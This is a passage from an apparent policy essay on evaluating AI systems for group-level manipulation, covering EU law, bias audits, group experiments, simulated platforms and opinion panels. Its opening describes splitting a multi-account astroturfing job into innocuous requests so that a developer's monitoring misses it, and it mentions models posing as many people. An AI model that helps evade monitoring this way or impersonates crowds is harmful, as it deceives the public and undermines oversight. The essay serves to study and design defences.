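Refusals like these would do less to stop a synthetic consensus. An operator who wants to make a bus route look popular could ask for one cheerful post written as a pensioner, another as a student, and so on. Each request is harmless on its own, and real people make similar ones. A more relevant test would be to ask a model to run 20 accounts that pose as strangers to one another and check whether it refuses. Another would be to split the same job into separate requests and check whether the company's monitoring connects them.

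### What European law requires

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously distort the behaviour of groups as well as individuals. But as *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* points out, the ban applies only if the practice causes significant harm or is likely to. That would be hard to show if an assistant had moved millions of people by one point each.

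The Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess "systemic" risks, those that could affect society on a large scale. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks they must always consider, and defines it to include targeting large populations. It mostly lets companies choose their own tests, so a company could try to meet this duty with experiments on individuals.

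The Act's stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those intended to influence voting, were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them to December 2027 for this kind of system.

Even then, these rules would probably not cover Tsirtsis and colleagues' biased post editor, because it isn't meant to influence votes. The ban probably wouldn't apply either, since an accidental bias involves no manipulative technique and its harm would be hard to prove. The company might therefore have no duty under either rule to check its editor for bias.

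Another law, the Digital Services Act, may close part of this gap. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union to assess every year whether their services, including their algorithms, could harm public debate or elections, and to take reasonable steps to reduce the risk. They must also assess any new feature that could have a critical effect on such risks before they introduce it. These duties apply whatever the company intended. If a large social network built a biased editor into its site, the law could well require it to look for the bias.

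The gap is wider if people write a post with a separate assistant and paste it into the network. The network's operator doesn't control the assistant and may not know that anybody used one, and the assistant's developer doesn't run the network.

The Digital Services Act also lets approved researchers request private data from large platforms to study systemic risks, under detailed rules that took effect in October 2025. Researchers might use these requests to study how coordinated accounts spread a message, but they can obtain only data that a platform already has. They can't use a request to make a platform run an experiment, and data from a social network doesn't include its users' conversations with an AI assistant elsewhere.

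### Auditing a model's outputs

Each route to group influence needs a different test. For an accidental bias, the easiest test is to give a model many similar tasks and check whether its outputs lean in a consistent direction, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did with post editing and Grok's explanations.

A small bias is much easier to find in a model than in public opinion. Suppose a model that edits posts moves them toward one side by an average of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and individual edits typically vary around that average by 0.1. An auditor can compare each post with its own original, so about 800 posts are enough to detect the bias reliably. Testing 13 topics would take 10,400 edits, which would cost $520 even at five cents each, the price Chen and colleagues paid for a whole conversation.

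An outside auditor can do this without seeing private conversations, by using public or invented posts. But a model may respond differently to users depending on what it has stored about them, in which case the auditor would need test accounts with different histories. A company can also change a model's hidden instructions overnight, so the results of a January audit may not hold for the assistant people use in June.

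Unlike an opinion survey, an audit can find a bias before it has had much effect, but it can't show whether the bias changes anyone's mind.

### Testing what people pass on

Researchers could learn something about spillover by also asking participants in an ordinary individual test to write mock social media posts. Costello and colleagues did this with 3,996 Americans, who discussed a conspiracy theory with an AI system that argued either for or against it. The AI substantially changed people's beliefs in both directions. It had a large effect on their posts when it argued against the theory, but little effect when it argued for it.

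If the researchers had measured only beliefs, they would have missed this difference. The false arguments could change the beliefs of the person who heard them but might have reached fewer of that person's friends. Nobody read the posts, so the experiment can't show whether friends would have believed them. Showing the posts to a second group of participants would be a fairly cheap way to find out.

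### Experiments with groups

Researchers could compare group and individual influence directly by randomly assigning groups of 20 people to one of three conditions. In the first, members discuss a policy among themselves. In the second, each member talks privately with an AI system that argues for the policy before the group discusses it. In the third, AI agents argue for the policy within the group's discussion. If the AI writes the same total number of words in the second and third conditions, any difference in the final vote between them would show whether it had more influence in private conversations or in the group discussion.

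A public vote followed by a secret one would show whether people had changed their minds or were just going along with the others. Asking participants afterwards whether they noticed any influence would test the claim about detection. The researchers could run the study twice, once with openly artificial agents and once with agents posing as people, though they would have to tell participants about the deception at the end.

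Such an experiment is affordable but much larger than most so far, because each group counts as a single result. If the average opinion typically varies by 10 points from group to group, detecting a five-point difference would require 64 groups in each condition, or 3,840 people altogether. Paying them $20 each would cost $76,800.

The results would apply most directly to small groups of strangers. Researchers could repeat the experiment with existing groups, such as clubs or classes, but members would learn one another's opinions and might quarrel after the study.

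### Simulated platforms

A simulated social network can contain thousands of artificial users, and researchers can repeat a campaign on it with one detail changed. They can use it to study questions that would be unethical to test on real people, such as how many hostile accounts it takes to turn a community against a minority. Defenders can also use it to count the accounts their detector misses.

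A simulation's result may depend on how its artificial users behave, as *TeleTwin* showed with a simulated Telegram. Before relying on a simulation, researchers should check that it reproduces something already measured in people, such as the 25% tipping point in the naming game or the effect of a fake up-vote. Passing one of these checks wouldn't validate the simulation for every other question.

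Simulations of invented people pose little risk to privacy. The risk is greater if the simulations copy real users' posting histories, and an operator could use an accurate copy of a community to rehearse a campaign against it.

### Monitoring real populations

A holdout that withholds a new AI feature from whole communities would give the best evidence of the feature's total effect. Only the platform can arrange one, but it would lose some income from the delay and have a reason not to publish an embarrassing result. An independent body could reduce the risk of the platform hiding the result by agreeing on the method in advance and publishing the result whatever it was.

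Running an opinion panel doesn't require a platform's permission. Under the assumptions used earlier, surveying the same 7,800 or so people repeatedly would be enough to detect a shift of one percentage point. At $5 per interview, a monthly survey would cost $468,000 a year, which a government could easily afford but most university departments probably couldn't.

The panel would be much more informative if AI companies published when and where they released each major change to their assistants. Suppose an audit found that an update in June had started to tilt answers in favour of rent control. Researchers could then check whether support rose after June, and whether it rose first in countries that received the update first. Together, the audit and the survey would give stronger evidence that the update shifted opinion than either would alone. The panel would need to have started before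 June, because researchers couldn't survey earlier opinion afterwards.

Researchers could learn still more by linking panel members' answers to their conversations with AI, but this would create a dangerous collection of private information. People tell assistants about their health, families and finances as well as their politics. Asking panel members only which assistant they use, and how often, would reveal less but be far safer. A government could also misuse the results to spot a change of opinion early and suppress it, even if no AI caused it.

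| Test | What it would detect | Who holds the data | Cost | Privacy or surveillance risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual conversations | Direct persuasion of one person | Developer or researchers | Moderate | Low, if participants consent |
| Audit of many outputs | A consistent bias in answers or edits | Anyone with access to the model | Very low | Low, with public or invented posts |
| Groups of people and AI agents | False majorities, tipping points and spillover in small groups | Researchers | Moderate to high | Moderate, because members see one another's opinions |
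| Simulated platform | Weaknesses in detectors, and campaigns worth studying further | Researchers | Low to moderate | Low, unless it copies real users |
| Platform holdout | The total effect of one feature on connected users | Platform | High for the platform | Moderate, because users may not know they are in an experiment |
| Opinion panel | A slow shift in a whole population | Survey organisation | High | Moderate, or very high if linked to private conversations |

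### Individual tests as a first screen

Tests on individuals have advantages that no alternative fully shares. A developer can finish one before releasing a model, compare the results with those of earlier models, and use a control group to show that the model caused the change. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* also argues that small harms to individuals could add up to a large one for society, so a small effect in an experiment can serve as a warning.

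The warning may sometimes be false. Karthik Tadepalli argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that AI's success in experiments has not carried over to the real world. The record of influence campaigns partly supports this. But few investigators have measured changes in opinion, so the lack of evidence for real-world persuasion is not strong evidence that it isn't happening.

A good result on an individual test can also be falsely reassuring. A model might be poor at winning arguments but good at posing as 100 different people, and an editor can tilt a debate without arguing with anyone. The individual test therefore works best as a screen for direct persuasion, alongside a bias audit, which takes few enough resources to repeat for every major update.

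Developers could reserve the expensive group experiments for models that raise concern in either test, can operate many accounts, or will reach a large share of a population. Reach matters even when the measured effect is small. A one-point shift may be unimportant in a specialist tool with 10,000 users, but it would be a good reason to run a group experiment before putting the same model into a product that half a country uses.
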